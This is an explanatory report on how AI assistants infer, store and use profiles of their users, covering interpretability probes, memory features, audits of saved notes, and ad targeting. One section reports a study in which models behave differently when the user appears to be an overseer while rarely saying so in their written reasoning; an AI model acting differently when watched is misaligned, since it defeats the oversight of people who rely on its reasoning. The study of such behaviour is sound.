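A mention of Kwanzaa could lead a model to suggest certain films simply because the subject has come up. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the model first decides who the user is. Similarly, if Nadia asks for dinner ideas just after the gluten-free cake, the model might suggest a gluten-free dish because it assumes she has coeliac disease, or only because the conversation was already about gluten-free food. The suggestion is the same either way, but a dashboard that displayed "coeliac disease" could be showing a health inference that the model never made.

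### Belief Self-Distillation

Training a probe requires correct answers, and these are hard to get for a model's assumptions. Nadia can say whether she has coeliac disease, but she can't say whether the network treats her as if she does. Belief Self-Distillation, which Holmov and colleagues published in September 2026, takes the answers from the model itself. In their terms, a "belief" is whatever the model's answers imply about the user. The method has four steps:

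1. The researchers give the model a conversation and a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the person's income is low, middle or high. They record the probability of each answer, repeat the question with different wordings and orders, and average the results. The average is the model's belief.
2. One copy of the model, called the teacher, processes the conversation alone. A grid of learned weights, A, compresses its activations at one layer, h, into a much shorter list of numbers: v = Ah.
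3. A second copy, the student, receives the question but never sees the conversation. Another grid, B, expands v to full length, and the software adds the result to the student's activations.
4. Training compares the student's answer probabilities with the belief from step 1 and adjusts A and B to bring them closer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The gap between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

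KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an option in the belief, q is the student's probability for it, and Σ adds the products over all the options. Suppose the model's belief about Nadia's income is 20% low, 70% middle and 10% high. A student with no information about her might give each option a third, for a divergence of about 0.30. If training moves its answers to 25%, 65% and 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.007. Everything the student has learned about Nadia must have come through v, so v both records the belief and can be used to change it.

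Holmov and colleagues applied the method to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 58,000 conversations, roughly 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts. The list v had 128 numbers, which for Llama was one thirty-second of the original length. The 13 attributes included gender, income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI. None covered a goal like Nadia's job search or a value like her loyalty. The closest were whether the user meant well and whether they wanted the truth or confirmation of their views.

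The researchers tested whether v could change a belief by pushing it from one answer towards another, for example from male to female, and counting how often the model's answer changed.

| Model | Steering through v | Steering the raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Steering through v worked best on all three models, but it was imprecise. On Llama, changing one attribute also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve. If Nadia used such a control to correct the model's assumption about her income, its assumptions about her education or politics might change too.

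The test also favours the method, because A and B had been trained on the same kind of multiple-choice question. Outside the questionnaire, the evidence includes individual examples in which steering changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story. Holmov and colleagues also found that what a model infers about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request.

They then checked whether probes trained on scripted statements, such as "I don't have much money", worked on natural conversations. They scored the probes by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1 that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. On Llama, the score fell from 0.99 on scripted messages to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on the model's beliefs scored 0.70 on the natural conversations.

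Part of the fall may reflect a change in what counted as correct. The correct answer was what the user had said for scripted messages, but the model's own multiple-choice answer for natural conversations. Even so, a near-perfect score on scripted introductions is a poor guide to how a dashboard would perform in real use.

A questionnaire has its own weaknesses. The options for education were "school" and "university", with no "can't tell", so the model had to divide its probability between them. Answers also varied with rewording and reordering. On average, 72–78% of the versions of a question produced the most common answer. A question can also prompt an inference that played no part in the reply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* about asking a model afterwards whether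 it had suspected a test, since the question lets it combine clues it had not combined before.

### Similar assumptions in different models

The three models represented users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues compared how each model arranged the same users relative to one another, and found an average similarity of 0.75 (where 1 is identical), against 0.01 for shuffled data. They also rotated one model's user vectors to fit another model, using conversations on which the two disagreed. The second model's probe then identified the first model's belief 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. The representations are therefore not similar enough to transfer a user's vector reliably from one model to another.

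*What gives you away* also found that the wording features that changed the probes' outputs on its main model had much the same effects on three others, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) extends the evidence to models with 1 to 24 billion parameters.

The average user vector in all three of Holmov's models corresponded to a European man with a middle income, no interest in politics and good intentions. Only the good intentions came with high confidence, and the researchers think the conversations they used probably shaped this default. A different test can produce a different default. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama models for a story about the user, and the main character was almost always female.

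### Accurate readings of false beliefs

Choi and colleagues define a model's "revealed beliefs" about its user by how the model acts. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the assistant names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the person as living in Japan. The researchers trained a second model, a decoder, to answer questions about the user from the first model's activations.

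Choi and colleagues tested the decoder on real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. Its answers matched Llama-3.1-8B's revealed belief 73% of the time and the person's actual gender only 61% of the time. They could run this comparison only for gender on the smaller of their two models, because the questions they tried in the other cases pushed the answers too strongly in one direction.

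Suppose the network treats Nadia as having coeliac disease when she doesn't. A dashboard that displays "coeliac disease" reports the network's assumption accurately, even though the assumption is false. If the dashboard displayed "no coeliac disease" instead, it would be right about Nadia but would hide the reason she keeps getting gluten-free recipes. Developers who judge such a tool by how often it is right about people could choose the dashboard that misreports what the network assumes.

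### Models that only their developers can read

Companies that run models on their own servers do not let users see the activations, but the developers can see them. Anthropic's researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed traits that the model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation.

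The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. The researchers traced the fault to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. But the method also produces false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than single claims. They released trained versions of the method only for open models.

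People outside these companies can still study how replies change with who the user appears to be. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave 24 models the names of different users. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 22 of them became less confident that they would act as they had just said they would. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence fell by 5 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 1.4 points when the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure.

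The newest models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so less than 2% of the time, although their behaviour changed significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. These tests involved famous people whom the models could recognize, so they provide little evidence of what a hosted model assumes about someone like Nadia. But they suggest that reading a model's reasoning would be an unreliable way to find out.

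### Why deleting a stored profile leaves this layer untouched

If Nadia deletes a saved note, the assistant stops receiving it, but the model can still infer the same information from a new chat. Neplenbroek and colleagues scripted conversations with no stored user profile, and the models still formed assumptions about the user from a few remarks about food and hobbies. Removing names and addresses from a message would also leave clues in its grammar, emoji and subject matter.

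Correcting an assumption appears easier than preventing one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the group a user had stated, that group became the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had stated nothing and the researchers steered the models towards "no information", the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Nadia could probably get a model to treat her as someone who eats gluten, but getting it to assume nothing about her health would be harder.

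### The Latent Mirror proposal

In November 2026 Huang and colleagues proposed an interface called Latent Mirror, which would let people inspect and change a model's assumptions about them. Nobody has built it. In their example, a user notices that an assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. Latent Mirror would search the user's past conversations and the network's activations for a common cause. It might suggest that the assistant had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once, and show the passage. The user could then suppress the assumption and compare the replies with and without it.

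That comparison would let users check the explanation themselves. It would still depend on methods that Huang and colleagues describe as unreliable, because steering can have side effects and descriptions of activations can be invented. For a hosted model, the company would also have to run the tool and would decide which assumptions to display.

Latent Mirror would also need to store a lot of data. Tracing a habit across conversations requires months of chat history. A correction would have to last longer than the activations it changed, so to stop the assistant from ever again treating Nadia as having coeliac disease, the company would have to keep a record about her health.

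## How do assistants build a lasting profile, and how accurate is it?

Because the implicit user model disappears after each reply, an assistant can recognise Nadia next month only if some software has saved information about her or can look it up. Companies have built such records in several ways since 2024, differing mainly in when the software saves information and whether it later revises it.

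### ChatGPT's notes and "dreaming"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, two months after the first test. ChatGPT wrote short notes during a conversation to use in later ones. In an example from OpenAI, a kindergarten teacher who prefers 50-minute lessons gets lesson plans of that length without asking again.

OpenAI explains in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, that this design relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. ChatGPT could not use anything in later chats that it had not noted at the time. The notes were also not updated, so they went out of date and sometimes conflicted. The news site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one note about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. Both notes may have been right when saved, but an exercise plan based only on the marathon note could harm the user.

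In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, the background process that reads past chats and combines what it finds. It can pick up details that nobody asked ChatGPT to save. If Nadia mentions while planning a holiday that a new colleague starts in May, a process that reads all her chats could connect this with her questions about notice periods. Dreaming ran alongside the saved notes for a year, and OpenAI says this version was never good enough to work on its own.

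The June 2026 version also updates entries as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to suggesting restaurants near the user's home. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel has replaced the list of separate facts. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth of its previous level, so it could afford to offer them the feature.

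A date in an entry can prompt the software to revise it, so Nadia's plan to start a new job by the summer could expire on time. But nothing in the profile would show that her employer had cut her notice period, so the old figure would stay until she mentioned the new one. Prose may also make some mistakes harder to spot than a list does. "Nadia has coeliac disease" stands out in a list, but "Nadia enjoys baking and follows a gluten-free diet" mixes a fair conclusion with a false one.

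Some paying users can still choose the older saved notes on the web, according to a Chinese report on the launch, 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026). That older system prioritizes notes by taking into account how recent they are and how often the user returns to the subject. Frequency is a reasonable guide to how much a project matters to someone, but a poor one for values. Nadia might mention her CV thirty times in a fortnight and her loyalty to her colleagues once a year.

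### Gemini and context packing

Google released Personal Intelligence as a beta in the Gemini app in January 2026. Users choose which Google services to connect, and Gemini can then draw on their email, photos, searches and YouTube history as well as their chats. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes the amount of data as the main technical problem. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that limit many times over.

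Google calls its solution "context packing". For each question, the software finds relevant pieces of personal data, condenses them and places the result in the text that the model reads. Suppose someone asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip:

1. The model works out what it needs to know, such as where the hotel is, when the person arrives and what they like to eat.
2. It searches the connected services for the hotel booking, flight times and past restaurant reservations. Part of this search builds on dense retrieval, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It can therefore find a relevant email that shares no words with the question.
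3. The software selects and condenses what the searches return until it fits.
4. The model writes its recommendations from that selection.

The assistant therefore builds much of this user model only when the person asks something. Nadia's inbox might hold her employment contract, a recruiter's message and a receipt for her partner's shoes. A question about careers would produce a different picture of her than a question about presents, and neither picture needs to be written down beforehand. The assistant can then make mistakes because its search missed something. If it finds a booking but not the cancellation, it may draw the wrong conclusion even if every email it used is genuine.

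### Claude and Copilot

Claude's memory used to rely on a summary of past chats that refreshed every 24 hours, and a small number of organisations still have that version. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* a change to short files on separate topics, which Claude updates during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next chat starts with the new date. Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. For paying users, Claude can also search old conversations. This is a separate function, and it appears as a step in the chat.

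Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists subjects that Claude does not store by default, including health, religion and politics. Users can allow these, but Claude never saves some other information, such as immigration status or criminal history, even on request. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as one example of a sensitive fact worth allowing. By default, Claude should save neither a real allergy nor a false note that Nadia has coeliac disease. The rule limits the damage from a wrong inference about health but doesn't make the inference more accurate. Claude might still save a note that Nadia likes gluten-free food, because it looks like a matter of taste.

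Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, gained a memory in July 2025. Microsoft's announcement gave "I prefer Python for data science" as an example of a remark it would remember (alliparrett, 2025). Microsoft says that Copilot merges related memories, updates outdated details and displays a notice when it saves a memory. The company scheduled a further feature, which uses the chat history itself to personalise replies, for general release between mid-September and late October 2026. WinCert's *Copilot may be using more of your data than you realize* describes a setting that also lets Copilot use activity from Bing, MSN and Edge.

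### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Companies explain how they build a profile but not what ends up in it. To see the contents, Dash and colleagues used data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI under the right of access in European data law and then donated. Each donor had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT actively for at least 90 days.

The researchers searched the files for traces of "bio", the internal tool ChatGPT used to save memories, and matched each entry with the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the donors, an average of about 32 each. In conversations that produced at least one entry, roughly one message in eleven triggered one.

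Users made 84 explicit requests, which accounted for 4% of the entries and came from 25 people. OpenAI's "strong cues" must therefore have included much besides instructions. The donated data does not fit The Decoder's account that ChatGPT's 2024 system saved only what users told it to save.

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the entries.

| Type of content | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one |
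|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special category data | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Only about 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, but more than half the people had at least one, and 35% had an entry about their health. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned a sensitive subject, ChatGPT would have saved at least 50 or so sensitive entries without a detected request.

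That calculation relies on GPT-4o's labels. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time on the two legal categories, but with the model only 74% of the time. Because sensitive entries are rare, even a small error rate could greatly inflate their share. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary entries, those mistakes would make up about two-fifths of the 7%. It could also have missed sensitive entries, so the true share might be higher.

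The 28% figure understates how many entries contain personal data under European law, which defines it as any information about an identifiable person. Each entry belonged to somebody's account, so nearly every entry about a user would count. The figure is more useful as a rough share of entries that contain identifying details such as a name or an occupation.

The psychological labels are more reliable, since the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time. Desires dominated the psychological entries, but 16% recorded an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. An entry could fall into several categories. Values were counted as beliefs, so at most about 6% of all entries could have recorded a value. If Nadia's saved notes followed the same pattern, they would contain far more about what she wanted than about why she wanted it.

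Dash and colleagues argue that ChatGPT favours lasting information about a person over passing states. Their evidence is that entries about desires and intentions far outnumber those about emotions. But they treated whole categories as lasting and did not check how long individual entries remained true. For example, one entry recorded that someone was preparing for a job interview, which would stop being true within weeks.

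Nearly three-quarters of the participants were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. The audit also covers only the notes that the "bio" tool saved, not what dreaming writes when it reads across someone's whole history.

### Rewording a question before ChatGPT reads it

The same researchers built a tool called Attribution Shield to help people avoid sensitive entries. An open model reads a message before the user sends it and predicts the memory that ChatGPT would save. If the prediction contains sensitive information, the tool warns the user and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

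The models learned to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking from very little data. One approach trained them on about 87 examples from five people, and another showed them ten examples in the prompt. Two of the researchers compared the models' predicted notes with ChatGPT's real ones and found roughly four in five very similar.

They also ran the imitation on every message, not just those from which ChatGPT had saved something. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to 32–35%. This hints at what a system could collect by reading everything, as dreaming does, although dreaming may select and combine information differently.

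The researchers tested the rewordings on 36 messages. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewordings less personal than the originals, and the researchers found that about nine in ten still led to a useful answer. They had chosen messages that triggered a memory without any earlier conversation, which makes the task easier. The test also compared only the wording of the messages and didn't check what ChatGPT saved.

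The method could fail on Nadia's requests. "How do notice periods work?" is already impersonal, and it reveals her plans only when combined with her CV. The cake request is a worse case, because a tool that removed personal details might turn "a gluten-free cake for my friend" into "a gluten-free cake recipe" and delete the only evidence that Nadia herself eats gluten.

### A faithful note can be false

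Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. This figure is the average share of words in each memory that appeared somewhere in the user's messages or earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the average was 47%.

A long enough history contains most common words, so this measure can give a high score to a false entry. If Nadia once asked whether her friend might have coeliac disease, most of the words in "Nadia has coeliac disease" are in her history. Counting earlier memories as evidence also lets one mistaken entry support the next.

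A second test provides better evidence. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the person's history, and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with about 94% of the ratings. Some of the low ratings were too low because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded. A name that looked invented may have come from someone's CV.

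ChatGPT was therefore mostly faithful to the conversations, but whether the entries were true of the people is a separate matter. Nadia's requests could lead to any of these notes:

| Saved note | What Nadia typed | Faithful to the conversation? | True of Nadia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wanted a gluten-free cake for a friend" | A request for a cake for a friend | Yes | Yes |
| "Has coeliac disease" | The same request | No | No |
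| "Has coeliac disease" | "I'm coeliac", to save explaining about her friend | Yes | No |
| "Is looking for a new job" | Questions about notice periods and her CV | Only as an inference | Yes |

Someone who checked the notes against the chat would approve the false entry that copies Nadia's own words and doubt the true one about her job search. Only Nadia, or evidence from outside the conversation, could confirm whether either entry is true. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants judged inferences about themselves and rated 77.2% as accurate. GPT-4o's 77% measures only how closely saved notes followed a conversation, so the two figures aren't comparable.

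Many of the known errors Google lists for Personal Intelligence are false conclusions drawn from genuine records. In Venkatachary's example, Gemini might see a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and conclude that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother. Shared accounts on YouTube and similar services cause the same confusion, as Nadia's partner did in the calculation about her job search. A confirmation email can also mislead Gemini, which may recommend the next book in a series because the user bought the first, even though the user returned it the next day.

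Other errors concern time and relationships. Gemini may treat an upcoming application deadline as past, or mistake a mother for a grandmother. It may suggest an anniversary dinner to a user who has since divorced. Google also warns that corrections do not always last, so a user who says they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google does not say how often any of this happens, so readers cannot tell from its list how much to trust a typical answer.

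Gemini sometimes applies a correct fact about a user where it doesn't belong, a fault Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, it might plan a trip to Australia around coffee because the user likes coffee shops, or suggest only running socks when someone with a marathon coming up asks which socks to buy.

### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI has published scores for three abilities. The recall test uses questions that depend on an earlier fact, such as which flash would suit "my" underwater camera. The preference test checks, for example, whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal ideas. The third test uses questions whose right answer changes over time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the results for 2025 and 2026, and 爱范儿 adds those for the original design.

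| Ability | Saved notes (2024) | Notes and early dreaming (2025) | New dreaming (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The original notes almost always failed the tests in which time mattered, which supports OpenAI's explanation for replacing them. The new version still fails a quarter of those tests and more than a quarter of the tests on preferences.

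OpenAI designed these tests itself. All the ones it describes use questions that a memory helps answer, so a system would not lose points for mentioning coffee in every itinerary. The scores also don't measure whether the remembered facts are true. If Nadia's profile wrongly says she has coeliac disease, a system with better recall will give her gluten-free recipes more reliably.

### From one request to a fixed trait

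In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) examined the steps that such scores combine: extracting facts about a user, choosing those relevant to a new question, and using them in a reply. They compared real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with the artificial ones that researchers often use.

In a test of extracting profiles from conversations, an open model listed lasting attributes of 47 real users and 30 artificial ones. Three annotators then judged whether the conversations supported each of the 1,983 attributes. The share they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real users than for artificial ones, so these systems are probably less accurate than tests on artificial conversations suggest.

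Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the uncertain cases by cause. Of these, 53.9% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that a user "is learning French" after one request for a translation. Another 20.3% lacked evidence in the text that the annotators saw. A further 16.1% came from confusing the content of a task with the person, such as crediting the user with five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. Nadia's imaginary coeliac disease would belong in this last group.

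The judgements are rough. Agreement between the annotators was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators judged strangers from excerpts, so they could assess only whether the text supported an attribute. Because WildChat has no user accounts, the researchers grouped conversations by internet address, which may have merged people who live together.

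Many of the mistakes seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' decisions, and it caught 93% of the problematic attributes, although about four in ten of those it flagged were fine. In a trial with 250 attributes, the software sent the flagged ones back to the original model for revision, and the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. A system like this could record that someone once asked for a French translation and wait for more evidence before inferring that they are learning the language.

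The models were worse than people at choosing which user attributes to use. The annotators considered about 20% of attributes relevant to a given question, while the five models selected between 40% and 60%. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. The models' selections matched each other more closely than they matched the annotators', so using a second model to check the first would miss many of these errors. Training the small model on human judgements raised the proportion of its selections that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%.

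In the last step, the models received only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, and each wrote one reply with them and one without. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average ratings, but these were only slightly above neutral. Newer models may do better, but this test removed two common sources of failure, since the models did not have to find the attributes or choose between them.

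As judges, several of the models gave higher marks to replies that mentioned the user's attributes with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators rated replies with and without such phrases almost the same. A developer who relied on those models to evaluate personalisation could end up with an assistant that mentions users' attributes more often without being more helpful.

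Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person receiving a reply should ideally judge it. Nadia would know better than any annotator whether a dinner suggestion suited her. But a gluten-free curry looks like any other, so she would have no reason to suspect a mistake in her profile unless the assistant told her why it had chosen the dish.

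## Who else uses the profile, and for what?

An assistant's profile of Nadia is also valuable to others. A recruitment agency would pay to reach someone who is about to change jobs, and her employer would probably like to know. Companies also use what they learn from conversations to train new models and to work out which users are children.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August they were running in more than 40 countries and earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). They appear below replies on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

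According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system compares the topic and intent of the current conversation with the wording of each advertisement, the web page it links to and the advertiser's "context hints", which describe conversations where the product might be relevant. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets a person's intent over several messages. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats and memories.

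| Account | Advertisements? | Information used to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Go, personalisation on | Yes | Current chat, general location, past chats and memory, reactions to earlier advertisements |
| Free or Go, personalisation off | Yes | Current chat and basic context such as general location or language |
| Free or Go in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland | Yes | Current chat, location, time of day, type of device |
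| Free, with lower message limits | No | None |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu | No | None |

Ad personalisation appears to be on by default in the United States. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed past chats as a signal from the first day, and the help page explains how to turn personalisation off. Teixeira's *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (2026) reported the same use of chat history in Brazil.

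In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI relies on consent for personalised advertisements (*Europe privacy policy*, 2026). *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described this as a choice users would get before personalisation began. But Notebookcheck pointed out that people in the EEA and Switzerland had nothing to agree to at launch, because OpenAI did not yet offer personalised advertisements there.

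When several advertisements are eligible, an auction picks one. The version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* written for advertisers calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI does not give the formula, but auctions of this kind usually work as follows:

- score = maximum bid × relevance
- price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

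Suppose three firms want to advertise below the answer to Nadia's question about notice periods. The figures are invented.

| Advertiser | Maximum bid | Relevance, this chat only | Score | Relevance, with past chats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll software | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Recruitment agency | $4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| CV-writing service | $3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

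Based on this chat alone, Nadia could be a manager, so the payroll firm wins and pays $2.50 for a click (2.0 ÷ 0.8). If the system also uses her past chats, which include the CV, the recruitment agency wins and pays $3.00 (2.7 ÷ 0.9). The agency sees nothing that Nadia wrote, but OpenAI earns 50 cents more from a click because its system has inferred that she is job hunting.

The agency may still learn something about Nadia if she clicks its advertisement. Advertisers can add tracking tags to their links, so the agency could use a separate tag for advertisements aimed at people who want to leave their jobs. A visitor who arrives with that tag has probably been discussing leaving a job. If Nadia then enters her email address, the agency can connect that guess to her name.

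OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. To do that, its software has to recognise when a conversation is about someone's health, so the rule limits how OpenAI uses that inference but doesn't stop the software from making it. The boundary is also hard to draw. OpenAI's example of a good match is a meal kit advertised to someone researching recipes, but a request for a gluten-free cake could be about both cooking and health.

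### Contact lists and tracking code

Advertisers can also supply information about the people they want to reach. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) describes a test by the news site 404 Media, which bought two advertisements telling users that ChatGPT wasn't private. The site aimed them at people discussing privacy, AI and current technology. OpenAI also let it upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI would match to ChatGPT accounts.

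*ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) adds that the reporter used nobody's personal data, so his test shows how easily a stranger can place an advertisement in ChatGPT. The evidence that targeting works with lists of phone numbers and email addresses comes from OpenAI's instructions.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 matched users. Cox describes the minimum as more than 25,000 entries on the list, which is less strict because some entries won't match an account. The minimum still applies after the advertiser subtracts an exclusion list, so an advertiser can't target one person by uploading 25,001 people and excluding the other 25,000 in the same campaign.

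Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people. If Nadia's employer advertised her job before telling her, it could use a short list to hide the advertisement from her. With a large list, an advertiser can also multiply its bid by up to ten for the people on it. In the example above, the CV-writing service would beat the agency in the auction if it doubled its bid for a list that included Nadia.

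OpenAI told 404 Media that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear, and that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. It did not say whether it scrambles raw addresses on upload, as Meta does. Digital Applied (2026) reports that OpenAI's terms forbid lists bought from data brokers.

OpenAI also collects information about users from other websites. It gives advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code that reports what visitors do on the advertisers' sites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, recorded the traffic from a phone and found that ChatGPT links a cookie to the user's account. When the user later opens an advertiser's page, the pixel sends the cookie back to OpenAI with details of the page. Buchodi observed 936 different pixels across 1,029 web addresses.

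The recordings show that OpenAI can connect visits to accounts, but not how it uses that connection. OpenAI's European policy says the company uses information from advertisers, such as purchases, to help show more relevant advertisements. This is hard to reconcile with the help page, which tells users that advertisements rely on "information that stays within ChatGPT".

### What other companies do

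Meta uses conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose advertisements and other content on its services, including Facebook and Instagram. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, this includes some conversations through its smart glasses, but Meta says it excludes subjects such as health, politics and religion. A remark to the assistant can therefore affect what someone sees in a different app, and they may not realize the two are connected.

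Microsoft's Copilot shows advertisements in the chat. The Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity had none in early December 2026, according to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026), although Google was hiring someone to bring them to Gemini. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements and has made this a selling point. Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy* notes that Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertisements in chatbots the day before OpenAI's test of them began. Anthropic's promise removes one reason to exploit a user's profile, but it is a business decision that the company could reverse.

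### Training on conversations and conclusions

Google trains its models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini uses in its replies, though it says that it does not train them directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries. If Gemini reads a recruiter's email and tells Nadia that she seems to be looking for a job, the full email stays out of the training data but the conclusion can go in. Axios reports that Google will also train on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out.

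ChatGPT users can opt out of having their chats used for training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls, or by filing a request in OpenAI's privacy portal. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default, and Opting Out Is Harder* (2026) explains that the setting is on by default for consumers and off for business customers. In September 2026, some users complained on a forum that the setting had switched back on after an app update or a change of plan. These are individual reports, and OpenAI says it respects people's choices.

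Opting out does not affect data that OpenAI has already used. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but not those it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account for training.

People may also read conversations, so a chat that a user thinks only a machine will see may not be private. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes paid reviewers. 404 Media also investigated this work, and its test advertisements linked to that investigation.

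### Age prediction and safety

OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether each user is under 18, based on the age they have given, how old the account is, when and how they use it, and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI uses the estimate to adapt ChatGPT to the user's age and to avoid showing advertisements to minors. According to Notebookcheck, the model's worldwide release began on 18 August 2026.

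People can't opt out of this user model by turning off memory or personalisation. It is easier to justify than most, since a child can enter a false date of birth. But OpenAI's help page gives no error rate, and the signals can be misleading. If Nadia's niece did her homework on Nadia's account every afternoon, the system might mistake Nadia for a teenager.

Safety is also why ChatGPT still makes limited use of context when memory is off. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reports that safety systems may draw on earlier conversations to adjust a reply in rare, high-risk situations. This can happen even in a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in the user's history, though OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days. There is a reasonable case for this exception, because a message that seems harmless alone can look different after an earlier one about self-harm.

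### Parents and employers

A teenager and a parent can link their ChatGPT accounts. The parent can then manage some settings and receives an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. A mistaken alert could harm the parent's rights or the teenager's privacy, but the link is voluntary and can be ended at any time.

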